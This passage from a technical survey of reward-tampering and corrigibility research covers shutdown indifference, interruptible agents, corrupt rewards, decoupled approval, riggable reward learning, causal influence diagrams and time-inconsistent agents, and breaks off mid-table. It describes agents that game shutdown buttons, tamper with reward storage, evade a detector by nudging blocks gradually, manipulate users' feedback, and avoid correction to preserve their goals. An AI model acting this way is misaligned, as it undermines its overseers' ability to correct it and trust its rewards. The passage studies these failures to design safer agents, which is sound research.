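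The other fault is that the agent can "manage the news". Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Just watching the toss has an expected value of 5. The agent could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so E[U_N | not pressed] is 10, and compensation makes the pressed case worth 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm. If it can't reach the button, it might commit to doing something destructive if the coin lands tails, so that the programmers press the button.

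Armstrong's original version largely avoids this problem by using something like a quantum measurement for X, whose outcome is independent of everything before it. But a person who presses a button for a reason does not act independently of earlier events, and human feedback is meant to respond to what the agent does. Soares and colleagues thought that counterfactual reasoning might fix the news management. They were less hopeful about the neglected machinery, because compensation for lost shutdown ability is central to the method. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a cruder version, which gives the agent a reward for shutting down equal to what it expected to receive once it had reached the point where a person could press the button. Depending on the particular numbers, such an agent may still take a route that avoids that point.

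Orseau and Armstrong studied agents that a person repeatedly interrupts during training in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). In their example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting a box indoors and 1 for carrying one in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and carries it in, and it gets no reward. The average reward for working outside is therefore 0.5, less than for sorting, so the robot learns to stay inside.

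Their solution treats the interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own policy, as though it had decided to stop. Whether this helps depends on the learning rule. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the value Q(s, a) of each action in each state by moving it toward r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. This target stays the same even if a person forces the robot to do something else next. Sarsa, a close relative, uses the value of the action actually taken next, so interruptions distort its estimates unless the designers modify the algorithm. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning still converges to the behavior that would be best without interruptions, as long as the interruptions leave it enough room to explore. However, they assume that the designers wrote the correct reward function from the start, so the result doesn't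 apply to an agent that is still learning what to value.

### Corrupt rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, asked what an agent can learn when any of its reward data may be wrong. The cause could be a broken sensor, a deceived supervisor or the agent's own interference. A corrupt-reward MDP is an ordinary MDP with a true reward function R and a corruption function C. In state s the agent doesn't see R(s) but

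R̂(s) = C_s(R(s))

The agent's performance depends on R and is measured by regret, the difference between the true reward the agent collects and the true reward the best policy would have collected in the same environment.

One of the paper's examples is a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. From the readings alone, the robot cannot determine whether to distrust the reward for standing in the shower or the reward for baking cakes. The paper's no-free-lunch theorem formalizes this problem by showing that, if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy.

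The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1. In the mirror image, the true reward of each state is 1 − R(s), and the corruption function is adjusted so that the agent observes exactly what it would have observed in the original. The agent therefore behaves identically in both. If it collects a total of G over t steps in the original, it collects t − G in the mirror image. Let M and m be the most and the least that any policy can collect in the original. The regrets are then

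original: M − G

mirror image: (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m

They add up to M − m, so one of them is at least (M − m)/2. M − m is also the regret of the worst possible policy in the original environment. Choosing the environment where M − m is largest gives the theorem.

An agent therefore needs some assumption about how its data can go wrong. Limiting the number of corrupt states is not enough for an ordinary learner, even when it can easily reach every state and most states are fairly good. Everitt and colleagues construct cases in which an agent that treats the observed reward as evidence about the true reward, and tries to maximize the true reward, still has an average regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With a hundred such states, this is 0.99 out of a possible 1. The agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it cannot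 use observations from other states to detect a false reading.

Decoupled feedback changes that by letting an agent in state s receive information about the reward of some other state s′. For example, someone in the kitchen can tell the robot that the shower is worthless. Suppose there are two states, of which at most one is corrupt, and the agent hears in both that state 1 is worth 0 and state 2 is worth 1. This must be true, because if it were false, both states would be corrupt. An agent that learns only about its present state would see 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, and could rule out only one of the four possible reward functions. In general, if at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn the true reward of a state by observing it from one state known to be safe, or from more than 2q states and taking a majority vote. Everitt and colleagues prove that its average regret then goes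 to zero.

The majority vote works only if errors stay where they arise. Everitt and colleagues find this plausible for faulty sensors but think that people with systematic biases require other assumptions. They also note that an agent cannot distinguish feedback that is correct everywhere from feedback that is wrong everywhere in the same way. If an assistant changes a user's opinion in the kitchen, the user will give feedback based on the new opinion in every other room too.

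### Decoupled approval

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues turned decoupling into a training method for neural networks in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020). Their agent learns from a supervisor's approval, which takes a proposed action's long-term consequences into account, so the agent can choose the action with the highest expected approval at each step. In state s, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, a, asks the supervisor about the other, k, and learns only from the feedback on k.

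Suppose the supervisor's approval is 1 for working and 0 for tampering, and tampering adds 10 to whatever feedback comes next. An agent that asks about the action it takes receives 1 for working and 10 for tampering. A decoupled agent that tampers half the time receives an average of 1 + 5 = 6 when it asks about working and 0 + 5 = 5 when it asks about tampering. Tampering raises both averages equally, so working still receives the higher feedback.

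The proof for policy-gradient learning works in the same way. This method adjusts the policy along ∇log π(k | s), the direction that makes k more likely, in proportion to the feedback. With δ(s, k) for the true approval and c for the corruption, the expected adjustment is

E[(δ(s, k) + c) ∇log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c] E[∇log π(k | s)]

The last term splits into a product because a and k are independent, and its second factor is always zero because probabilities sum to one. This leaves the adjustment the agent would have made with uncorrupted feedback.

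Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, the simulated world that Kumar and colleagues built for studying tampering. REALab has no protected reward channel. It stores the feedback as the distance between two blocks on the floor, and the agent can push or carry them. In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each and then unlocks a door to a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode. The experimenters counted an episode as tampering if the stored value ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

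| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval for the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Approval for the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
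| Standard, trained on rewards it cannot touch | 6% | 14.8 |

Decoupled approval with policy gradients matches the last row, which shows how often blocks move when the agent has no incentive to move them. Most of the improvement over standard learning comes from using approval, even without decoupling. An agent that maximizes approval one step at a time has no reason to seek out the blocks, but it still grabs them if its route to the apples passes close by, and decoupling removes much of this remaining interference.

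The penalty failed because an agent could learn to evade its detector. The detector had caught every case of tampering by an agent trained without it, but an agent trained against it learned to shift each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. The decoupled agents needed no detector, and their supervisor did not give tampering lower ratings.

That supervisor was a neural network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment does not show how well people would judge actions the agent never took. The proof also assumes that tampering raises the feedback on every query by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings, because some actions mainly raise the feedback that they themselves receive. For example, an assistant that flatters its user may make the user especially fond of flattery. The assumption did not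 hold exactly in REALab either, but the method still worked.

Applying this to people requires deciding which feedback counts as true. Kumar and colleagues consider a personal assistant and take the true feedback to be the user's idealized preferences before any manipulation. They treat a false report of someone's preferences and a lasting change in those preferences as the same kind of corruption, because the agent may observe the same feedback in both cases.

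### Learning a fixed hidden reward

Another approach gives the agent no reward signal to maximize. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, a person knows the true reward parameter θ and the agent does not. The agent starts with a probability for each possible θ and treats what the person does as evidence:

P(θ | behavior) ∝ P(behavior | θ, agent's actions) × P(θ)

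The agent then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under this distribution. This is direct learning of a fixed reward. Changing the person's behavior doesn't change θ, and Uesato and colleagues observe that an agent unsure of θ has a reason to keep its sources of feedback reliable. In later work on reward tampering, Everitt and Hutter derive the corresponding guarantee from causal diagrams.

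The approach depends on a likelihood model, P(behavior | θ, agent's actions), that correctly describes how people with different values behave, including how they respond to the agent. Suppose Alice's assistant starts with a probability of 0.5 that she values burgers. People who value burgers order one in 80% of weeks, and people who don't value them order one in 20%. If Alice orders a burger, the assistant's probability that she values them rises to 0.8. Now suppose the assistant can show her advertisements that make either kind of person order a burger in 80% of weeks. With a correct likelihood model, an order after the advertisements is no evidence of her values, and the probability stays at 0.5. If the model leaves out the effect of advertising, the probability rises to 0.8 after an order and falls to 0.2 otherwise, for an average of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

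Whether the assistant exploits this depends on how it plans. If it predicts her orders with the same faulty model, it expects the advertisements to have no effect. But it may predict her orders accurately and still misinterpret them, or discover by trial and error that advertising leads to higher reward. In either case, it has a reason to influence the evidence, even though it cannot change θ itself.

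An agent with a wrong model can also err without influencing anyone. Everitt and colleagues describe a CIRL agent that mistakes its supervisor's behavior in one state for a wish to stay there, and so greatly overrates that state. Such inference usually assumes that people pursue their goals nearly optimally, which they often don't. It also needs well-calibrated uncertainty, which Uesato and colleagues consider a key difficulty for neural networks.

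Learning from people can also fail if the agent is set to learn about the wrong thing. Soares and colleagues imagine programmers who tell an agent to maximize people's internal satisfaction and let it find out what satisfies them, expecting to complain if it goes wrong. The agent would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people, because it is uncertain only about what satisfies them, not about whether satisfaction is the right goal.

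### Riggable and influenceable learning

Armstrong and colleagues set out to describe every way of learning a reward function from experience, good or bad. A history h is the complete sequence of the agent's actions and observations. A reward-learning process ρ assigns to each complete history a probability distribution over reward functions, P(R | h, ρ). The agent also has a prior, a set of probabilities for the environments it might be in. The value of a policy π is

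V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R(h)

The agent thus scores its whole history by the reward function it ends up with, which is a version of scoring by the later θ.

The running example is a child who asks one parent for career advice and adopts the answer as its reward function. The reward function for a banker, R_B, is easy to satisfy and yields 10, while the one for a doctor, R_D, yields 1. The learning process is always the same, but its properties depend on what the child believes about its parents.

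| The child's belief | Result of asking the mother | Result of asking the father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, on either career with equal probability | R_B or R_D, half each | R_B or R_D, half each | uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is an independent coin toss | R_B or R_D, half each | R_B or R_D, half each | unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker, the father doctor | R_B for certain | R_D for certain | riggable |

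A process is *unriggable* if, from every point in every history, the agent's policy cannot change the expected reward function, which is the average of the candidate reward functions weighted by their probabilities. Otherwise it is *riggable*. In the last row, the child learns nothing from the answer and in effect chooses its own reward function.

A process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, and the agent's experience merely reveals those facts. Formally, there must be a rule η that assigns reward functions to environments, such that

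P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h)

where μ ranges over the possible environments. When the parents agree, there is a fact about which career they favor, and asking either of them reveals it. When their answers are independent, no rule η fits. Consider the environment where the mother would say banker and the father doctor. A child who hears "banker" from the mother becomes certain of R_B, so η must assign R_B to this environment. But a child who hears "doctor" from the father becomes certain of R_D, so η must assign R_D to it as well.

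Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still allow serious manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent will play chess as white or black, and the agent is then given a reward function for winning with that color. Before the toss, the agent can choose to swap the two reward functions without swapping the colors, so that it is rewarded for losing. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap because losing a game of chess on purpose is much easier than winning one.

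Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every complete history, provided that the set of possible environments is large enough. The proof starts from the expected reward function before any evidence and, for each environment, adds the adjustments that all the answers available there would cause. For the child with independent parents, the starting point is (R_B + R_D)/2. Each "banker" adds (R_B − R_D)/2 and each "doctor" subtracts it. The resulting rule is:

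- both say banker: (3/2)R_B − (1/2)R_D
- they disagree: (1/2)R_B + (1/2)R_D
- both say doctor: (3/2)R_D − (1/2)R_B

If the mother says banker, the father is equally likely to say either, and the average of the first two lines is R_B, as it should be.

The theorem gives only limited reassurance. Two processes with the same expected reward functions have the same optimal policies, so the chess agent would still swap its goals and lose on purpose if its learning process were replaced by the matching uninfluenceable one. Designers need a process that learns from the facts they had in mind, and a rule that gives a child minus one-half of the reward for becoming a doctor is unlikely to be what any parent meant.

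### Worse by every candidate reward

Riggable processes can lead to a stranger failure. In a variant of the earlier example, the child still knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, but asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1 whichever career turns out to be right.

| Choice | Score by R_B | Score by R_D | Reward function learned | Score the child counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
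| Ask the mother | 10 − 1 = 9 | 1 − 1 = 0 | R_B | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | R_D | 1 |

Asking the father is better under both reward functions, but the child compares 9 with 1 and asks the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, which means that the agent chooses a policy whose every possible result is worse than every possible result of some alternative, according to every reward function the agent might learn.

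They prove that an agent with an unriggable process never chooses a policy whose results are worse than another's by every candidate reward function. If one policy's results are better by every candidate, they are also better by any average of the candidates. Neither policy can change the expected average, so the better policy has the higher value, and an agent that maximizes value will not choose the worse one.

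For riggable processes the theorem is that some relabeling of the reward functions leads the agent to sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabeling replaces each candidate with another function but leaves the learning process and all mixtures of candidates intact. If a process is riggable, there is a last point at which two actions, a and b, lead to different expected reward functions. Call these R₁ and R₂. The proof relabels the candidates so that each gives a constant score after a, a score exactly 1 higher after b, and 0 everywhere else. It sets the remaining numbers as follows:

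| | Score after a | Score after b |
|---|---|---|
| Relabeled R₁, expected if the agent takes a | 1 | 2 |
| Relabeled R₂, expected if the agent takes b | −1 | 0 |

The agent gets 1 by taking a, 0 by taking b, and 0 by avoiding the choice, so it takes a. Under every candidate reward function, b would have been better by 1. A riggable process might not cause such a loss with its actual reward functions. The theorem shows only that the same way of learning would cause one with some other reward functions, so designers cannot count on the learning method itself to prevent it.

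### Counterfactual reward

Armstrong and colleagues also show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose someone tells an agent to maximize the reward function that will be in a certain envelope in an hour. The agent can choose its own reward function by writing one and putting it in the envelope. If the instruction instead refers to the reward function that would have been in the envelope had nobody switched the agent on, the agent can still put a note there, but it learns nothing from its own note about what would have been there.

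The general construction uses a fixed default policy, π₀. The counterfactual reward function is the one that the original learning process would have produced had the agent followed π₀:

P(R | η, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) P(R | h, ρ)

The agent's actual policy does not appear on the right-hand side. The reward function depends only on the environment μ and the default, so the agent's actions can reveal it but not change it. Suppose the child's default is to ask the mother. Since she would say banker, the reward function is R_B whichever parent the child actually asks. Asking the father now scores 10 and asking the mother 9, so the child no longer gives up a point of reward to hear what it already knows.

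Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a small grid with money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. The banker reward function gives 10 for the money, and the doctor reward function gives 1 for the stethoscope. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. The father is one square away and the mother is two squares away. An agent that asks neither parent keeps an equal mixture of the two reward functions. The counterfactual agent's default is to go straight to the mother, so the experimenters treated her answer as the correct reward function and scored both agents by it.

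| The parents' answers | Ordinary agent's own estimate | Ordinary agent's true score | Counterfactual agent's true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent, each equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same, either equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the ordinary agent walks to the mother for an answer it can already predict, because R_B becomes official only when the agent hears it. When both parents would say doctor, it avoids them and goes for the money, which still counts at half value until it asks. When the parents' answers are independent, it asks the father because he is closer, though half the time the mother would have disagreed. The counterfactual agent has none of these problems, but the comparison somewhat favors it because the experimenters define the right answer by its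 default.

The default policy doesn't have to be good. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate this with a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later serves drinks. It earns 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and loses 1 for each drink it serves to someone without one. It also loses 1 if it asks to see an ID, or if a human check finds that it made a mistake at the door, but humans check only 1% of the time. If a customer looks too young and has a one-in-three chance of being an adult, handing over a wristband is worth about 0.99 to the robot and refusing is worth 0, so it gives everyone a wristband.

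Armstrong and O'Rourke instead reward the robot based on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had checked every ID. Checking everyone is a bad policy, with an expected score of −1, but it would reveal who is an adult. With this reward, the robot can no longer create customers by handing out wristbands. It serves only people it believes are adults, and it doesn't have to check their IDs.

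The agent needs an accurate model of what would have happened if it had acted differently, and Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that it has one. The designers also have to decide many things beforehand, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. Armstrong and colleagues expect that almost any process that people can modify while it is running will be riggable, so protecting it against manipulation means giving up the ability to correct it later. For example, if the staff took a wristband away from an adult who had drunk too much, the robot would still earn its reward for serving him, because an ID check would have given him a wristband. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore advise against the method where people are meant to have real control over the agent.

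## Current-reward-function optimization and causal influence diagrams, 2019 to 2021

Earlier researchers had used separate formalisms for self-modification, manipulated feedback and delusion boxes. Between 2019 and 2021, Everitt and colleagues brought most of this work into one formalism, causal influence diagrams, and argued mostly by tracing the arrows in these graphs. They drew each tampering problem as a path and each remedy as a change to the agent's objective that removes the path.

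### How to read the diagrams

A causal influence diagram consists of nodes, which stand for variables, and arrows that form no loops. Round nodes are chance events, square nodes are decisions, and diamond-shaped nodes are utilities, the numbers whose sum the agent tries to maximize. A solid arrow into a chance or utility node means that one variable can directly affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision node is an information link, which means that the agent knows that variable's value when it decides. A policy can use only the information from these links.

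*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* has the example of a lecturer who decides whether to put a lecture online. The decision can affect how many students attend, but not how many of them are sick. Suppose the lecturer wants a lively discussion, which depends on attendance, and doesn't care how many people watch the recording. The arrows are:

- lecture online → attendance → discussion
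- sickness → attendance
- lecture online → views of the recording

The lecturer would benefit from healthier students, but no arrow leads from the decision to sickness. The decision affects the number of views, but no arrow leads from views to the discussion. Of the three, only attendance lies on a directed path from the decision to the utility, meaning a route that follows the arrows forward. The lecturer could therefore have a reason to influence attendance, but not sickness or views, as a means to a better discussion.

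*Agent Incentives* turns this into a theorem about instrumental control incentives. Let U be the total utility, and let X_d be the value X would take if the agent made decision d. U_{X_d} is then the utility that would result if X took that value while everything else followed from the decision the agent actually made. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy,

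E[U_{X_d} | what the agent knows] ≠ E[U | what the agent knows]

Suppose the discussion scores one point for every ten students in the room, plus one point if the lecture is online. Forty students attend if the lecture is offline and 25 if it is online. The lecturer's best choice is to keep it offline, which scores 4 instead of 3.5. If the lecture stayed offline but attendance dropped to 25, as if it were online, the score would be 2.5. Because 2.5 differs from 4, the lecturer has an instrumental control incentive on attendance.

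The theorem is that a diagram admits such an incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility. The "only if" half has a short proof. If no directed path leads from the decision to X, then X_d equals X for every d. If none leads from X to a utility, then changing X does not affect the utility. In both cases the two sides of the formula are equal, so there is no incentive.

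For the other half, the proof constructs numerical relationships along the path that create an incentive. This shows only that some situation with this diagram contains the incentive, because an arrow means that one variable may affect another, without specifying how much. If the diamond grid has no rocks, the agent gains nothing by changing what rocks are worth, even though the general diagram still has a path through that number. The diagram can therefore rule out an incentive when the path is missing, but a path doesn't prove that there is one. *Agent Incentives* also acknowledges that the method cannot compare the strength of two incentives, and that the modeler must already know which variables affect which.

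Information links allow a finer distinction between incentives. Suppose the lecturer polls the students about their plans before deciding whether to put the lecture online. Every path from the poll's result to the discussion goes through the lecturer's decision, so the lecturer can gain from making the poll more informative but not from rigging it. Everitt and colleagues treat an incentive as a reason to tamper only if some path reaches a utility without passing through the agent's own actions. Before looking for paths, they also delete any information link whose information could not improve the decision. They identify these links using d-separation, a graphical test for when one variable can carry information about another.

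### A reward function inside the graph

To draw the diamond grid, Everitt and colleagues divide its state in two. S_t holds the positions of the agent, the rocks and the diamonds at step t, and θ_t holds the two numbers that fix what rocks and diamonds are worth. This is an MDP with a modifiable reward function, and its reward at step t is R(S_t; θ_t). The agent's action A_t can affect both S_{t+1} and θ_{t+1}, so two kinds of path lead from the first action to the next reward:

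- A₁ → S₂ → R₂, in which the agent moves things into the goal area
- A₁ → θ₂ → R₂, in which the agent changes what the things there are worth

The designers want the agent to earn reward only by the path through S₂, but a standard agent maximizes the sum of both effects. Everitt and colleagues claim that such an agent may have an incentive to tamper with its reward function. They write "may" because an agent gains nothing by tampering if its reward function already gives every state the maximum reward.

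Their remedy changes one subscript. When a standard agent chooses its action at step k, with m steps in all, it maximizes

E[R(S_k; θ_k) + R(S_{k+1}; θ_{k+1}) + … + R(S_m; θ_m)] = E[Σ_{t=k}^{m} R(S_t; θ_t)]

A current-reward-function agent maximizes

E[R(S_k; θ_k) + R(S_{k+1}; θ_k) + … + R(S_m; θ_k)] = E[Σ_{t=k}^{m} R(S_t; θ_k)]

Such an agent scores the future by the present θ, as the Gödel machine did. It might earn more if θ_k were different, but θ_k is already fixed when the agent chooses A_k, so that action can't change it. The diagram for the first action's objective no longer has an arrow from θ₂ to the reward, so the agent has no direct reason to flip a switch that changes θ₂.

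The agent needs a way to find out what reward θ_k would assign to a state it has only imagined. Everitt and colleagues call this query access to the reward function, and they expect it to be feasible in many applications because a reward function is usually a computer program. In the grid, the designers give the agent the reward formula and tell it which tiles hold the two numbers. In a harder environment, they would also have to ensure that the reward function can take the agent's representation of the world as input.

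Planning with a model of the world does not by itself prevent reward tampering. Many planning agents learn to predict reward from the rewards they have received. If such an agent wanders over the tiles a few times, a good model will learn that flipping them increases reward, and the agent will plan to flip them. The current reward function does not make this prediction, because it scores only rocks and diamonds, not future rewards.

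Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, tested the idea on a version of the grid modeled on the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, where the player changes the rules by pushing words around. The task is to collect diamonds, but the grid has more rocks, and pushing the word for "reward" makes rocks count. The standard agent soon learned to push the word and collect rocks. The current-reward-function agent left the word alone and received less reward, but did much better at collecting diamonds. It learned without a model, by estimating how many rocks and how many diamonds its behavior would bring into the goal area, and it maximized whichever estimate counted under the current rule. This was easy because the grid has only two kinds of object to count. The researchers expected other agents that learn without a model to be harder to convert to current-reward-function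 optimization.

### Plans that a later self abandons

A current-reward-function agent can still undo its own earlier work. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent whose θ changes partway through from rewarding both rocks and diamonds to rewarding only diamonds. The agent fills the goal area with rocks, then removes them to make room for diamonds. Economists had long studied this behavior, called time-inconsistency, in people.

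Impatience is the usual example of time-inconsistent preferences. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but once the 30 days have passed, they take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed that if the weight on a reward depends only on how far off it is, plans stay consistent only when the weight shrinks by a constant factor per unit of time. He also proposed that people with inconsistent preferences choose the best plan among those they will be willing to carry out later.

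In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) extended the result to agents whose weights change with age. Plans stay consistent exactly when each later set of weights is a rescaled copy of the original. The same reasoning applies to θ. Doubling both numbers in the grid leaves the agent's plans unchanged, but changing the sign of one usually alters them.

Lattimore and Hutter also show how badly an agent can do if it doesn't foresee the change. One of their agents cares only about the present step and the next. It can leave now for a reward of 1/2, at the next step for 2/3, at the one after for 3/4, and so on. At every step it prefers to wait for the slightly larger reward, so it never leaves and gets no reward.

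In another example, an agent at step 1 gives weights of 2, 1 and 2 to the rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3. It can take a reward of 4 immediately, worth 2 × 4 = 8. Or it can go on, in which case it will later choose between two sequences of rewards:

| Rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3 | Value by the weights at step 1 | Value of what remains, by the weights at step 2 (3 and 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 0 | 2 + 3 + 0 = 5 | 9 + 0 = 9 |
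| 1, 1, 3 | 2 + 1 + 6 = 9 | 3 + 3 = 6 |

An agent that assumes it will follow its plan continues, expecting 9. At step 2 it abandons the plan, takes the larger reward at once, and ends up with 5 by its original weights. An agent that foresees this takes the 8.

Economists call these two planners naive and sophisticated. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) defines a naive agent as one that assumes its future selves will decide as it would now, and a sophisticated agent as one that knows its future selves will maximize their own utility and plans accordingly. If a changing θ replaces the changing weights, the naive planner is the TI-ignoring agent and the sophisticated planner is the TI-considering agent.

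A TI-considering agent plans by backwards induction. It starts from the last decision and works out what it would do in every possible state with every possible θ. It then takes those choices as given and solves the previous decision, and so on back to the present. A TI-ignoring agent uses a simpler procedure, in which it simulates whole policies, scores them by its present θ, and takes the first action of the best one. At the next step it repeats this with whatever θ it then has.

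Even a sophisticated agent may need to know which of several acceptable policies its later selves will follow. In the waiting example, Lattimore and Hutter find two policies that no future self would want to abandon. One takes the reward at odd-numbered steps and the other at even-numbered steps, and their payoffs differ. Lattimore and Hutter see this as another reason to use consistent weights where possible, but designers who want θ to change as an agent receives corrections don't have that option.

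### What each agent does in the grid

In the version of the grid where a user corrects a θ that wrongly favors rocks, suppose the stored values are +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds, and the designers want the reverse. The direct route to the work area leads past the user and takes one step, while a detour takes two. The agent has five steps in all, and once it reaches the work area, it can push one object per step into the goal area. There are three rocks and one diamond, and the reward after each step counts everything in the goal area.

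If the agent goes past the user, it will push in the diamond at the second step and leave the rocks alone. If it takes the detour, it will push in a rock at each of the last three steps.

| Agent | Its estimate for the direct route | Its estimate for the detour | Route it takes | Score by the designers' θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 | detour | −6 |
| TI-considering | −1 − 1 − 1 − 1 = −4 | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 | detour | −6 |
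| TI-ignoring | 1 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 9 | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 | direct | 4 |

The standard agent avoids the user because rocks are plentiful and it would rather be rewarded for collecting them. With three diamonds and one rock, it would have gone to the user to get its θ corrected. The TI-considering agent foresees that a corrected version of itself would collect the diamond, which it now counts as a loss. The TI-ignoring agent is correctable because it wrongly expects to keep collecting rocks after passing the user, and so doesn't avoid them.

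The diagrams account for the difference. For a TI-considering agent, Everitt and colleagues trace the path

A₁ → θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃

in which the first action's objective scores R₃ by θ₁. The agent has a reason to control θ₂ because θ₂ determines what it will do next. This is Omohundro's argument that agents guard their goals, drawn as a path. It passes through A₂, but A₂ here belongs in effect to another agent, one that may have a different objective, so the rule about paths through an agent's own actions doesn't apply.

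Modeling a TI-ignoring agent takes two diagrams, one for the world and one for the agent's beliefs. In the belief diagram, the agent also chooses A₂ to maximize reward under θ₁, so knowing θ₂ couldn't improve that choice. This makes the information link from θ₂ to A₂ irrelevant, and it can be deleted. No path then leads from θ₂ to any reward the agent counts, so the agent has no incentive to influence θ₂ in either direction.

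Indifference is a drawback when the reward function changes by accident. Like the ignorant robot in the tunnel, a TI-ignoring agent will cross the tile that makes diamonds worth −1 if that is the shortest route. Designers could penalize stepping on the tiles, and the agent would respect the penalty, but Everitt and colleagues leave open whether anyone can write such penalties reliably for complex environments.

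The paper calls an agent *corrigible* if it cooperates with correction, and distinguishes two degrees. A weakly corrigible agent has no incentive to stop the user from updating its objective. A strongly corrigible agent also has an incentive to keep the user able to do so, and to avoid changes that are hard to reverse and that the user might later object to. TI-ignoring agents are weakly corrigible but may not be strongly corrigible. One example is an agent that can start an unstoppable process for making diamonds. Even if the agent knows that the user wants only a million diamonds and will object to any more, it starts the process because its current reward function values diamonds without limit.

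A designer can combine the two types, making an agent that ignores future changes to one component but takes account of changes to another. A designer may also choose a type unintentionally by choosing a learning algorithm. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may be naturally TI-ignoring and Sarsa naturally TI-considering, which fits the finding that interruptions distort only Sarsa's estimates.

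### The three assumptions

The result for TI-ignoring agents requires three assumptions about θ.

- The reward function is private. The next state depends on the present state and action but not on θ: T(S_{t+1} | S_t, θ_t, A_t) = T(S_{t+1} | S_t, A_t). The diagram has no arrow from θ_t to S_{t+1}.
- The reward function is uninformative about transitions. Once the agent knows the past states and actions, seeing θ_t tells it nothing more about how the world responds to its actions.
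- Rewards are state-based. The score that θ_k gives to step t depends on S_t and not on the θ_t in force by then. The diagram has no arrow from θ_t to the reward at step t as the agent at step k counts it.

Each assumption rules out one way θ₂ could matter to an agent that ignores how θ₂ affects its later choices. Everitt and colleagues illustrate a failure of privacy with open-source game theory, which studies programs that can read one another's code. Changing its own reward function can be essential for such a program to get a good contract. Suppose a trader gives diamonds only to agents whose θ_rock is −1. The path A₁ → θ₂ → S₃ → R₃ then exists even in a TI-ignoring agent's beliefs, so the agent has a reason to change its θ_rock to −1. Alice's case showed that a person's θ isn't private either.

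The assumption about information fails if, for example, the user lowers the reward for rocks only after noticing that rocks jam the doors. The agent can then learn something about the doors from the new θ. This makes the information link from θ₂ to A₂ relevant, so it stays in the diagram, and the path from θ₂ to the reward returns. This failure is milder because that path runs through the agent's own later action. The agent gains by learning what the user knows, and it would lose that information if it forged θ₂.

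Rewards are not state-based if the reward function includes a bonus for every step at which the stored θ_rock equals +1. An agent scoring by θ₁ would then flip the number to collect the bonus. Omohundro gave an earlier example, an agent that valued having a zero in its own memory. A penalty for standing on the tiles is still state-based, because the agent's position is part of S_t.

The claim that a standard agent may tamper does not depend on the three assumptions, because the arrow from θ₂ to R₂ exists without them. The claim that a TI-considering agent may try to preserve its reward function does not depend on them either. But the assumptions limit what other incentives a TI-considering agent might have. When all three hold, no change to θ can serve its present goal better than keeping θ as it is. If one fails, the same agent may have a reason to alter the reward function it would otherwise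 protect.

### Remedies for learned rewards

So far, someone has specified θ directly as a pair of numbers. When the agent learns from people, θ_t comes from a reward model, a program that estimates what the user wants from all the feedback received so far, D₁ to D_t. The agent can then increase its reward through the path A → D → θ → R, by getting the user or someone else to give feedback that leads to higher reward.

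Everitt and colleagues add an expert and a fool to the grid. The user's true values for rocks and for diamonds are each +1 or −1 at random. The expert reports them correctly, while the fool is happy with anything and always reports +1 for both. A naive reward model treats every report as true. Suppose the agent can ask either the expert or the fool, then bring in one diamond, one rock, both or neither, with each object counting once.

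| Whom the agent asks | Average reward by the learned θ | Average true value to the user |
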